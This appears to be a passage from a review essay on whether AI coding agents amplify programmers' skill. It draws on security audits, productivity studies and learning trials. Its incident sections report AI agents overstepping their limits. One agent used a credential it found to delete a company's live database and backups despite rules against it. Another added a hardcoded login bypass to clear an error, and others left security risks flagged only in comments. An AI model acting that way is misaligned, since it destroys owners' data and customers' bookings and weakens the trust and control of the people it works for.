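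The audit found 1,186 flaws. Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one, and the median among those was six. The researchers rated 65.77% of the flaws critical or high in severity. Broken access control was the most common type and affected 64% of the apps. Just over half had injection flaws, which let an attacker insert commands through a form or a web address, and about half had faulty login checks. Apps under 5,000 lines averaged two flaws each, and those over 20,000 lines averaged twelve.

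Deng and colleagues sorted the flaws into three classes by how they seemed to have arisen:

| Class of defect | Share of flaws | How it would look on the booking site |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 13.5% | The agent adds a login check to the new cancellation page but leaves the older editing page open |
| Objective | 23.1% | The login keeps failing, so the agent adds a way around it to get the site running |
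| Knowledge | 63.4% | Nobody mentions that the server must check who is asking, and the agent leaves the check out |

The sample contains real examples of all three. One app's login code contained a note to add the password check later, but nobody did, so anyone who knew a user's email address could log in as that user. In another, the agent got past an error by creating a second login route with a fixed username and password. In a third, the maker told the agent to protect a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which only shifts each character by a fixed amount, and the agent did so.

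Most of the knowledge defects, and 55.5% of all flaws, broke a security rule that the request probably never mentioned. This fits the first two premises of the amplification argument. But the classification is partly guesswork, because the researchers inferred causes from the code, its history and its comments, without access to the makers' conversations with the agents.

The audit is weaker evidence about skill than its headline figure suggests, because the researchers did not record how experienced the makers were. They defined vibe coding by who wrote the code, so an engineer who let Claude Code write everything but read every line themselves would count the same as a first-time Lovable user. They found that flaws were similarly common in the Claude Code and Lovable groups. Lovable is aimed at amateurs and Claude Code started as a tool for programmers, so this could be a faint sign that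 the maker's background matters little. But the two products differ in other ways, and Lovable users who put their code on GitHub are probably more technical than most Lovable users.

The researchers also did not audit comparable apps written by people. They cite a figure from OWASP, a web security non-profit, that broken access control affects 3.74% of applications, but warn against comparing it directly with their own results because the methods are so different. Four AI auditors with full access to the code would probably find many vulnerabilities in human-written apps too. So the audit shows that live, AI-written apps are usually insecure, but not how much of that comes from the AI or from its users.

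### Which requests and safeguards helped

Deng and colleagues also tested whether makers could have avoided the flaws. For 70 of the flaws, they restored the project to its state just before the flaw appeared and asked an agent for the same feature again, without mentioning the flaw. They did this three times under each of eight setups, for a total of 1,680 runs. The baseline setup was OpenAI's mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra, given a short request of the kind a beginner might write.

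| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Asking for code that is "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Giving the agent ready-made security instructions | 11.9% |
| Asking for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Asking the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Using a stronger model | 26.2% |
| Using a weaker model | 39.5% |
| Writing a detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |

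The secretary could easily add to her prompt that her site must be ready for production, and that phrase alone more than halved the rate. A platform could also add it for her. This is some of the study's best evidence that coding agents narrow the gap between amateurs and skilled engineers, because it gives beginners much of the benefit of an expert's caution.

The detailed request produced much worse results. From the agents' logs, the researchers concluded that technical instructions led the agents to follow the request literally and use less of their own judgement about security. They advise people not to supply technical details they don't fully understand. But the researchers deliberately left the security requirement out of the detailed request, and an engineer who knew about row-level security would have asked for it, so the result doesn't show that expertise backfires.

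Small differences in the table mean little because, in 22% of cases, three identical attempts at a task gave both safe and unsafe results. Two makers could therefore enter the same prompt and get different levels of protection. The experiment also checked only whether the original flaw returned, so an agent that avoided it could still have introduced another.

In about a fifth of the runs where the flaw came back, the agent's log showed that it had identified the risk, but it left a warning or a comment in the code and carried on. An engineer who reads the code would see the comment, but someone who judges the site only by using it would have to notice the warning in the agent's messages, if it appeared there.

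### Code that somebody else has to change

If the secretary moves away, another volunteer will have to add doubles bookings to a site with several thousand lines of code that nobody has read. Two careful studies have looked at whether AI help makes such changes harder, and their results seem to conflict.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, dating each adoption by when a Cursor settings file appeared in the project. The study matched these projects with 1,380 others that used the same programming languages and had similar activity beforehand but never adopted Cursor.

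Adopters added 281% more lines of code in the first month than they otherwise would have, and 48% more in the second. After that there was no significant gain. The effects on quality lasted. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely problems rose by 30.3% on average, and code complexity rose by 41.6%. The complexity measure estimates how hard code is for a person to follow, for example because of nested conditions.

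These figures are totals for each project, and both warnings and complexity increase as a project grows. Once He and colleagues accounted for size and speed of growth, the rise in warnings disappeared and a 9% rise in complexity remained. Cursor therefore seems to have added about as many warnings as that much code normally would, while making the code somewhat more complex than it would otherwise have been.

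Hao He and colleagues estimate that projects slow down as their code becomes more complex. But by their figures, complexity would have to triple to cancel Cursor's effect on speed, so it can't explain why the gain vanished within two months. They think many developers became frustrated and stopped using Cursor. Some gain in speed remained in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings.

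*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested maintainability more directly, by timing participants as they extended other people's code. The study had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without. In the second phase, new participants each received one of these solutions at random and developed it further without AI.

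The second group took about as long and wrote code of about the same quality whether or not the first developer had used AI. Any advantage or disadvantage was at most small and very uncertain. In the first phase, developers who used AI finished about 31% faster, but they had chosen to use it and already favoured it, so that comparison was not randomised.

Borg and colleagues looked at one feature and one later change, while He and colleagues followed whole projects for months, over which small amounts of extra complexity can add up. But a scanner's complexity score is only an indirect measure of how long a change takes. Borg and colleagues' experiment measured the time itself, but took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common. Nearly all the people who wrote the first version were professionals and could tidy the AI's code before handing it over. Neither study included anything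 like the secretary's site, in which an agent writes the whole program and the owner reads none of it.

Newer research leans towards the more worried view. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) traces 302,600 AI-written commits in 6,299 projects, checks whether the problems they introduced remain in the latest version, and concludes that AI assistants create hidden maintenance work. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) cites earlier findings that AI-generated code contains 63% more "code smells", patterns that often signal trouble later, and that the tests agents submit frequently need additions. It also notes that most such research judged code when it was new, and that few people have studied the long-term burden.

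All these measures assume a person will make the next change. If an agent makes it, as Masad expects, tangled code may matter less. But agents also lose track of rules in code they wrote themselves, as happened with the speaker scheduler in the tests by Vir and colleagues.

### When the database disappears

The fullest accounts of agents damaging live systems come from people whose own businesses were harmed. One of these businesses, PocketOS, runs a larger version of the secretary's site. It sells reservation software to car rental companies, some of which have used it for five years. Its founder, Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database in April 2026.

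The agent was doing a routine job in a test copy of the system when a login failed. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a key that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that key for managing web addresses, and Crane says nobody there knew it could also delete data. A single command deleted the live database in nine seconds, with no request for confirmation. It also deleted the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

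The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the company later got its data back.

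Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and either could have prevented the loss. He also publishes what he calls the agent's confession, in which it lists the rules it broke. This is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model generates an explanation after the event the same way it generates any other text. But the company's rules did forbid destructive commands without permission, so written instructions were not enough. A recent backup with a different provider, which engineers have long recommended, would have limited the damage whatever the agent did.

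Experienced people do not always follow such advice. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev (2026) describes how Claude Code deleted the platform that held two and a half years of students' homework for his online courses. He was using Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud systems from a written record of what exists. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* says he knows Terraform well enough to teach it.

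Grigorev had changed computers and left that record behind, so Terraform began to build duplicates of everything. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete them. Meanwhile, he copied the old record to the new computer, and the agent loaded it without his noticing. The agent then used Terraform to destroy everything on the record, which now included the real platform. This also deleted the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the system, found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

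Before the incident, the agent had advised Grigorev to keep his new project separate from the old one, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent's judgement was better than the expert's on that point. Grigorev calls the incident his own fault. He now runs every destructive command himself, keeps backups outside Terraform's control, and has a program that restores the latest backup every night to confirm that it works. An amateur could copy these precautions from his post, but would need a reason to look for them.

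Skill seems to have mattered more in a case where the software crashed. In Every's *When Your Vibe Coded App Goes Viral—And Then Goes Down* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dan Shipper, describes launching a document editor he had built with Codex while running a business of about two dozen people. He did not understand its roughly 140,000 lines of code. Colleagues had used the editor without serious trouble, but after the public launch it kept crashing, and people could not open documents they needed. At four in the morning he was still watching agents try one repair after another.

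The editor was more or less stable within a week. Shipper concludes that anyone who can vibe code an app can also vibe fix it, but slowly, because each repair is an experiment that the agent has to write, test, release and watch. He thinks an experienced engineer would have run fewer experiments, because years of failures teach people which cause to suspect first. The amplification argument relies on this tacit knowledge, though Shipper is guessing how an engineer would have done.

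### Professionals' flaws and agents' reviews

People who think amateurs can build real software can fairly reply that professionals ship broken and insecure code too. In July 2026, Microsoft released a fix for the servers in front of its Microsoft 365 services, but the fix contained a bug that could make the servers lock up under a certain kind of load. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that the bug was in live systems around the world for more than three months before the outages of November. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with it.

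Professional firms have also had trouble with agents. According to a Financial Times report described by The Decoder and Tech Brew (2026), Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour outage in December 2025 by deleting and recreating part of a live system. Amazon disputes this and blames a misconfigured access role, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool or by hand. It has since required a second engineer to review access to live systems. Tech Brew also reports that Amazon began requiring senior engineers to approve juniors' AI-assisted changes, though a spokesperson disputed this. If Amazon did make that change, it at least believed that experience helps people catch agents' mistakes.

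*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. The figure doesn't show whether outages have become more frequent, since a large organisation that changes its software every day will have them with or without AI.

Agents can also do the checking, and the audit by Deng and colleagues is good evidence of this. The four AI auditors caught about 96% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice site. On the 200 real apps they produced 11,150 warnings, which the researchers, with help from agents, merged into 2,125 distinct ones. The checking agent cut these to 1,287, and the two human reviewers confirmed 1,186 of them, or 92%. The process took about 39 minutes of computing per app.

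A booking site's owner could therefore get much of a security specialist's expertise for little money. She would still have to know she needed it, and a general request would probably not be enough, since asking the agent to "review your changes" barely helped in the replay experiment. She would also have to get the flaws fixed without breaking the site, which even large institutions find difficult. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that IT teams are hurrying to repair flaws found by AI and that some of the repairs have caused system failures. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, reports that banks and the US National Security Agency blame some of the November outages on such repairs.

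### How to find out whether skill decides

Most of these cases lacked a safeguard, such as a database rule, a separate backup or a second person's approval. Skilled people are more likely to add safeguards, but a platform can also turn them on for everyone, as Palmer urged Lovable to do. To show that skill decides whether a product is robust, a study would have to separate the effect of the maker's knowledge from the effect of the safeguards that come with the tools.

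A trial could recruit people with no programming background, people with some, and experienced engineers, and test their knowledge beforehand. Everyone would get the same agent, number of days and brief for a site that takes bookings for sports courts. A randomly chosen half of each group would also get standing security instructions, automatic backups and a review by separate agents. Specialists who did not know who had built each site would then try to double-book courts, read other members' details and restore a deleted database.

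If the engineers' sites did much better even among people who had all the safeguards, skill would be the deciding factor. If the safeguards brought the beginners close to the engineers, the advantage would come mostly from having better tools. Shipper's experience suggests it is also quite possible that the safeguards would close the gap in security but not in recovery.

Researchers could get a rougher answer sooner from the existing audit. GitHub accounts show how long a person has been publishing code, so researchers could check whether apps by people with long histories had fewer severe flaws than newcomers' apps of similar size. They could also run the same auditors on human-written apps of similar size and purpose. To test maintainability, they could ask a new developer to add the same feature to each app some months later, as Borg and colleagues did, but let the developer use an agent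 and include apps made by amateurs.

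## From more code to more software in use

Even if agents made every program secure and easy to change, people would still have to decide what to build, approve it, publish it and get it to users. Researchers who have followed code through these stages find that AI has increased the amount of code far more than the amount of software people use. This could support the amplification argument, since experience is supposed to matter in these later stages, but none of the researchers measured the skill of the people doing that work.

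### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang tracked more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted autocomplete, agents that work under a developer's supervision, or agents that work unattended. They dated each person's adoption using public traces, such as Claude Code settings files, and Microsoft's internal records of who used GitHub Copilot.

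They matched each adopter with a developer who had been about as active over a similar 12 weeks one year earlier and had opened a pull request exactly a year before the adoption date. They chose matches from a year earlier because some people who seemed not to use AI in 2025 may have used it privately, which would have hidden part of its effect. The table shows how much more weekly output had changed for adopters than for their matches 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the burst of activity that comes with a new tool had died down.

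| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Unattended agents | Sum (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not applicable | +30% |

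Unattended agents cannot publish releases by themselves, so they have no figure in the last row. The sums match the researchers' headline figures of 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. No single group of developers achieved those gains, because the autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022 and the others from people who adopted agents in 2025.

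Because developers often adopt a tool just as they get busy, the researchers ran the same analysis on Docker, a packaging tool unrelated to AI. Developers who adopted Docker were still making 23% more commits months later. Even if that increase came entirely from timing, timing would explain only about a fifth of the 109% gain from supervised agents.

The figures for releases are less certain than those for commits. Among supervised agents, adopting Claude Code raised releases by 29%, but the estimates for Codex and Copilot's agent were close to zero. Release counts can also miss growth, because a project that publishes monthly makes twelve releases a year whether each contains ten improvements or thirty.

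The release figures also leave out amateurs. The researchers measured percentage gains, so they dropped everyone who had published nothing in the 11 weeks before adoption. That left 2,800 of about 17,300 Claude Code adopters. Someone who published a first program with an agent's help is therefore not counted. The whole study excludes people with no earlier commits. It also excludes Replit and Lovable, which the researchers describe as aimed mainly at non-developers, so it cannot show whether agents let amateurs build software.

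It does show who gained most among people who already programmed. With supervised agents, the least active quarter of developers, who had averaged 0.4 commits a week, made 217% more, or roughly one extra commit a week. The most active quarter, who had averaged about 21, made 62% more, or about thirteen extra. The relative gap between the two groups narrowed, but the absolute gap widened, as in the worked example of the expert and the novice.

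But activity on public projects is a poor measure of skill, as it was in Quispe and Xu's study. The headline percentages also give every developer equal weight, so a person who goes from one commit to two counts for more than one who goes from 100 to 150. Weighting each quarter by its commits reduces the 109% gain from supervised agents to roughly 70%.

### The weak-link model

Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model, in which every stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. When code is written faster, reviewers have more to review in the same number of hours. The gain therefore shrinks at each stage until people or better tools speed up that stage too.

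How quickly it shrinks depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, people need the two inputs in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels. The researchers estimate 0.25, close to that extreme, so if human effort became 10% more expensive relative to the other input, people would change the ratio in which they use the two by only about 2.5%.

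A simplified case with a single stage shows what this implies. Let X be the work that AI supplies, H the human effort and Y the output:

Y = [0.5X⁻³ + 0.5H⁻³]^(−1/3)

The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. The two inputs have equal weight and H stays at 1, so output is 1 when X is also 1. If AI doubles X, the sum in brackets falls from 1 to 0.5625 and output rises to 1.21, a gain of 21%. If AI makes X unlimited, its term disappears, the sum falls to 0.5, and output rises to 1.26. The first doubling therefore provides about four-fifths of the largest possible gain from AI, as long as human effort stays the same.

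The researchers' own model has five such steps, one between each pair of adjacent rows in the table above. They weight the earlier stage's output at 0.75 and human effort at 0.25 because these values, together with the elasticity, best fit the autocomplete figures. Autocomplete users produced about 3.3 times as much code, which in the model leads to 54% more files and 9% more releases, close to the 51% and 10% the researchers observed.

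By the same calculation, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by less than 10%. Tools that only write code had therefore delivered nearly all they could by 2022, and further gains have to come from help with the later stages. The data on agents fit this. A model in which supervised agents only wrote code would account for only about a third of their effect on files, commits and pull requests. For unattended agents, the same model predicts about the right rise in commits but far too small a rise in pull requests. Agents also run tests, describe changes and open pull requests, and the researchers think the gap between code and releases may narrow as agents take over more of this work.

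This evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers call the model highly stylised. They fitted two parameters to five results and assumed that both were the same at every stage, though reviewing a change and publishing a product are very different work. They also held human effort fixed, but a developer who saves time writing code can spend it on reviews.

### New apps and their users

Demirer, Musolff and Yang used app store data to study the last stage, whether software reaches users. They counted the new apps released each month and measured how much use those apps got in their first three months, by ratings on Apple's store and by downloads on the others.

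| Store | New apps a month before agents spread | New apps a month by spring or mid-2026 | Total early use of new apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 | About 100,000 | Roughly stable |
| Google Play | About 42,000, after years of decline | About 60,000 | Roughly stable |
| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 | About 13,000 | Falling, as before |

On a fourth site, SourceForge, which mainly offers desktop software, the number of new programs did not accelerate. The rise on the Chrome store began in 2024, before agents were common, so agents can't explain all of it.

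More apps are sharing about the same amount of use, so more of them have almost no users. On Apple's store, the share of new apps that failed to get ten ratings in three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. On the Chrome store, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. The number of apps that find a modest audience may not have fallen, though, because the share of Apple apps that reached ten ratings fell by a third while the number of new apps roughly doubled.

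One explanation is that the new apps are worse. If an agent lets someone publish a first version in a weekend, many people will stop there, without the testing and improvement that make an app worth keeping. The other explanation is that people struggle to find good new apps, because their attention and the space in search results have not grown with the number of apps. The researchers cannot tell which is right. They also had barely a year of data on agents, and successful apps often need several versions before they catch on.

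Researchers could separate the two explanations by looking at people who did install a new app. If they keep using it as often as people kept using new apps in 2023, the main problem is that people have trouble finding new apps. If they delete it within a day more often than before, the problem is probably the apps themselves. Stores also list each app's publisher, so researchers could compare first-time publishers with established ones, though established publishers would have the advantage of existing customers.

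App stores are poor evidence about the tools amateurs are best placed to make. A script for one office, a school-trips app or a camera tool for one blind user would never appear there, and neither would software that companies build for their own staff. Flat use of new apps is therefore evidence against a boom in popular software, but not against agents helping amateurs build private tools.

### A company that ordered a doubling

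A company that already has customers does not need app stores to find users. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year with AI. (Hao He also led the study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor.) The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code, so the researchers regard its results as closer to a best case than to an average.

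The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer, rose 2.31-fold.

It is uncertain how much of this increase AI caused. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same, and attributed about a 1.46-fold increase to AI. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for everyone at once, so the researchers can't tell whether better models, automatic reviewers or something else caused it. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave gains of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

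Engineers do not seem to have split changes to meet targets, because the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Developers worked about one more day a month, but this explains at most a fifth of the gain. Pull requests that fixed bugs grew faster than those that added features, and the researchers could not tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code.

The extra work landed on reviewers. The company's total number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by letting software do more of the reviewing:

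| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

After this change, the share of pull requests that reversed earlier code fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix shortly after an AI-written change than to open a new feature. If human review had been holding back bad code, more of it should have got through. Either the automatic reviewers did the job well enough, or these measures miss the damage. They would not detect an outage or code that takes twice as long to change a year later, and Hao He and colleagues say they can rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

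### Gains by job grade

Earlier studies of experience lacked data on output before and after adoption for each grade of developer. This company's data come close to filling that gap, though adoption was not random. Output rose 27% for developers in the lowest grade, 42% for senior engineers, and 39% for the staff engineers above them. The differences between these three grades could easily be due to chance. Managers' output rose 86%, apparently because AI let people who had written little code contribute more. Many managers at software companies used to be engineers, so their gain may come partly from skills they already had.

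If the true percentage gains are the same at every grade, AI has neither narrowed nor widened the relative gaps between grades at this company, though the grade that already opened the most pull requests has increased its absolute lead. But grade does not measure skill, and the count of pull requests leaves out reviewing, as did the count in the Copilot trial at Microsoft. The researchers do not report which grades did the extra reviewing.

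The age of the code mattered more than the developer's grade. AI users opened 44% more pull requests in projects created since 2022 and 12% more in older ones, though the 12% gain was not statistically significant. This is consistent with METR's first trial, in which AI slowed experienced maintainers of large, mature projects.

The heaviest users of AI roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5–26%, and light users gained nothing. Practice may explain this, since output kept rising as developers used AI more, but more productive people may also use AI more. Demirer, Musolff and Yang credit better models instead. Among the earliest adopters of Claude Code, the gain declined and then levelled off for months before jumping when Anthropic released a stronger model. At the company, AI users did not pull further ahead of non-users after any of three model releases, but so few non-users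 remained that a sizeable effect could have gone unnoticed.

### Code per engineer at Anthropic

Anthropic reported much larger figures in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document required to sell shares to the public, which it filed on 26 October 2026. It said that Claude wrote over 90% of its code in September, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) describes this as a 45-fold rise in productivity, but the figure measures only the amount of code. Anthropic's figure for the second quarter was eight times, so either code per engineer grew more than fivefold in about three months or the two figures measure different things.

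Kwa, the METR researcher who estimated that an eightfold rise in code meant about 2.5 times as much research, used a model similar to the weak-link model. Kwa's model combines code with everything else a researcher does. For an eightfold rise, the result depends only slightly on how easily one can replace the other. The model gives 2.7 to 2.9 times as much research whether the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 or 2, before any allowance for longer or less useful code.

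This stability is a mathematical coincidence that occurs when code grows about 7.4-fold, and it disappears when code grows 45-fold. In the same equations, a 45-fold rise means 3.7 times as much research if the elasticity is 0.5, 6.7 times if it is 1, and 12 times if it is 2. The larger figure is therefore a less precise guide to how much research Anthropic's staff get done than the smaller one was.

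Kwa also argues that the elasticity at Anthropic can't be very low. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and needed code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if AI did all the coding instantly, they could at most double the other work by spending all their time on it, so they would have no use for more than twice as much code, let alone eight times as much. At an elasticity of 0.3, they would now spend only 3.5% of their time coding, which Kwa finds implausible.

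That is hard to reconcile with the 0.25 from GitHub, but Demirer, Musolff and Yang count releases, while Kwa infers the value of code from the time people spend on it. Kwa's method works only if people spend that time sensibly. Kwa concedes that they may not, because working with agents is fun and makes it easy to build things nobody needs, like the project diagrams at METR. Where this happens, the amount of code can grow enormously without adding much research.

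Kwa quotes Anthropic's April 2026 assessment that AI had not come close to doubling the company's overall pace of progress, and that the speedup was concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". The two estimates may not conflict, because progress in AI also depends on computing power, which more productive researchers do not increase. Under a formula Kwa takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, 2.8 times as much research work would make progress only about 1.8 times as fast.

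### Where skill enters

The weak-link model supports the amplification argument if the human part of the work is where skill matters. In the simplified case, suppose an expert gets twice as much done as a novice in deciding, reviewing and releasing, so that the expert's H is 2 and the novice's is 1:

| Work supplied by AI (X) | Novice's output | Expert's output | Expert's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
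| 1 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 21% |
| 2 | 1.21 | 2.00 | 65% |
| Unlimited | 1.26 | 2.52 | 100% |

The expert's better judgement hardly affects output when code is scarce, because both people are waiting for code. Once code is plentiful, only judgement limits output, and the expert produces twice as much. The gap in output grows both in absolute terms and as a percentage.

This result assumes that the agent adds nothing to the human part. If the agent also reviews changes and prepares releases, and this adds 3 to each person's H, the expert has 5 and the novice has 4. With unlimited code, the expert's lead then falls from 100% to 25%. Agents seem to be starting to do this work. Their effects on pull requests are larger than code-writing alone would explain, and the company with the doubling target handed much of its reviewing to software without an obvious rise in faults.

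The model also treats the human part as one kind of work, but the late stages need different abilities. Reviewing a change to a payment system takes engineering knowledge, while a company could remove the wait for a manager's approval without hiring anyone more skilled. Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, that AI tools can clear bottlenecks as long as technical or institutional knowledge doesn't define the process. The remaining work would then favour people who understand either the code or the organisation, and many people who understand an organisation well have never programmed.

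Finding users may depend even less on engineering. An experienced engineer who publishes a court-booking app has to persuade strangers to try it. The tennis club's secretary already has members who need to book courts and will use whatever site the club gives them. Even if her site works, it will not appear in these figures, because she made no commits before she had an agent and her site is not in an app store.

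## Whether working with agents builds or erodes skill

If results depend on the skill of the person directing the agent, they also depend on people continuing to acquire that skill. Engineers mostly learned to specify, design and check software by writing it, and agents now do much of the writing. Agents could make today's experts more productive while leaving fewer people able to replace them. Beginners could also learn from agents by asking them to explain any line of code. In short experiments, people who hand their work to AI learn less, but nobody knows how this adds up over a career.

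### Learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how well developers learn a new tool while using AI. In their randomised trial, 52 mostly junior engineers had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several jobs at once. All had used Python at least weekly for over a year, but none knew Trio. They started from partly written code and a short explanation of the concepts. Some also had an AI assistant in a sidebar that could see their code and write the correct answer on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which they had known about in advance, though the researchers had encouraged them to work as fast as possible.

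The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The AI group's score was about a quarter lower, though the 17-point gap is often reported as "17% lower". The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance. Several people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up much of the time it saved them.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need when checking an agent's work. People who worked without AI made more mistakes with Trio during the task, and the researchers think they learned by fixing those mistakes.

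The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How people used the assistant | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
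| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their faults | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. This does not show that asking questions protects learning, because stronger engineers may be more likely to ask about concepts, and the better half of any group will beat that group's average. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how AI changes practice, also distinguishes the trial's finding that access to AI lowered the average score from the differences between ways of using it, which are only descriptive.

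Shen and Tamkin ran their trial at Anthropic, which has little commercial interest in showing that AI assistance impairs learning. But the assistant in the trial only answered questions in a sidebar, whereas a coding agent edits the files itself.

### Building a game with an agent

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students, who had been coding for about five years on average, to build a web game like noughts and crosses, but with a five-by-five board and two symbols per turn. Half of the students, chosen at random, used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that could not see their code and offered only general help and snippets of a few lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

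The agent group finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Students who knew less about web development did as well as those who knew more, so the agent had a levelling effect on the product. It did not have that effect on understanding. Each student answered questions about their own code without being able to look at the whole of it, and students with more background knowledge did better in both groups. The agent group did worse on three of the four types of question:

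| Question about the student's own code | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these named parts does it contain? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give about 50% on the second question, so students who had used the agent could barely recognise their own code. But anyone who has typed a snippet has an advantage in recognising it. The last question is closer to what a person directing an agent needs to know, and the groups did equally well on it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the question may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the site behaved without understanding the code.

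The students then had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well. According to the researchers' statistical model, the agent group's better starting code raised their scores by about 18 points, and their weaker understanding lowered them by about 20. The model rests on correlations, so those figures are rough, but the students who had started with the agent were clearly no better at continuing without it.

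Students who approved the agent's changes file by file scored 78% on the questions about their code, while those who accepted changes automatically scored 62%. The first group also knew more beforehand, and still scored below the chatbot group's average. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code scored only 64%, perhaps because they asked when they were already confused.

The extension task matters less if people will always have an agent. One participant asked why anyone should learn all this when AI can build it. The usual answer is that somebody has to notice when the agent is wrong. The study did not test that directly, nor did it test whether agent users had become better at specifying what they wanted, which they may practise more than people who write code by hand.

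### Where AI has helped people learn

The best evidence that people can learn from AI comes from outside programming. In the customer support study, for example, workers seem to have kept some of what they learned from the assistant even when they couldn't use it.

Whether people learn while using AI may depend on whether they still do the work themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam where nobody could use AI. In a different trial, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI judged their attempts and coached them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures, enough to move an average person ahead of more than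 four-fifths of their peers. The subjects are too different for a direct comparison, but learners in the second trial still had to do the task themselves.

A coding agent could work this way. A beginner could write the booking rules for a tennis club's website and ask the agent to find cases that break them. Claude Code already has modes meant to help people learn. But people have to choose the slower method, and Balepur's participants preferred the agent because it was quick and easy, even though they recognised that they understood less with it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, found that people with cheap AI help asked for it more often than people with expensive help. Those with cheap help also improved less than people without AI, though the evidence for that difference was weak.

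There is much less evidence that agents turn amateurs into competent engineers. Quispe and Xu found that developers who adopted Claude Code started using new programming languages, but they do not claim that the developers learned them. The robot engineers at AKE Technologies finished no more work with their agent after eight weeks. In *Build to Last* (2025), published on the education site fast.ai, a veteran programming teacher says junior engineers describe vibe coding solutions they don't understand. This evidence is anecdotal, as are most accounts of beginners who learned to program from an agent.

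### An hour and a career

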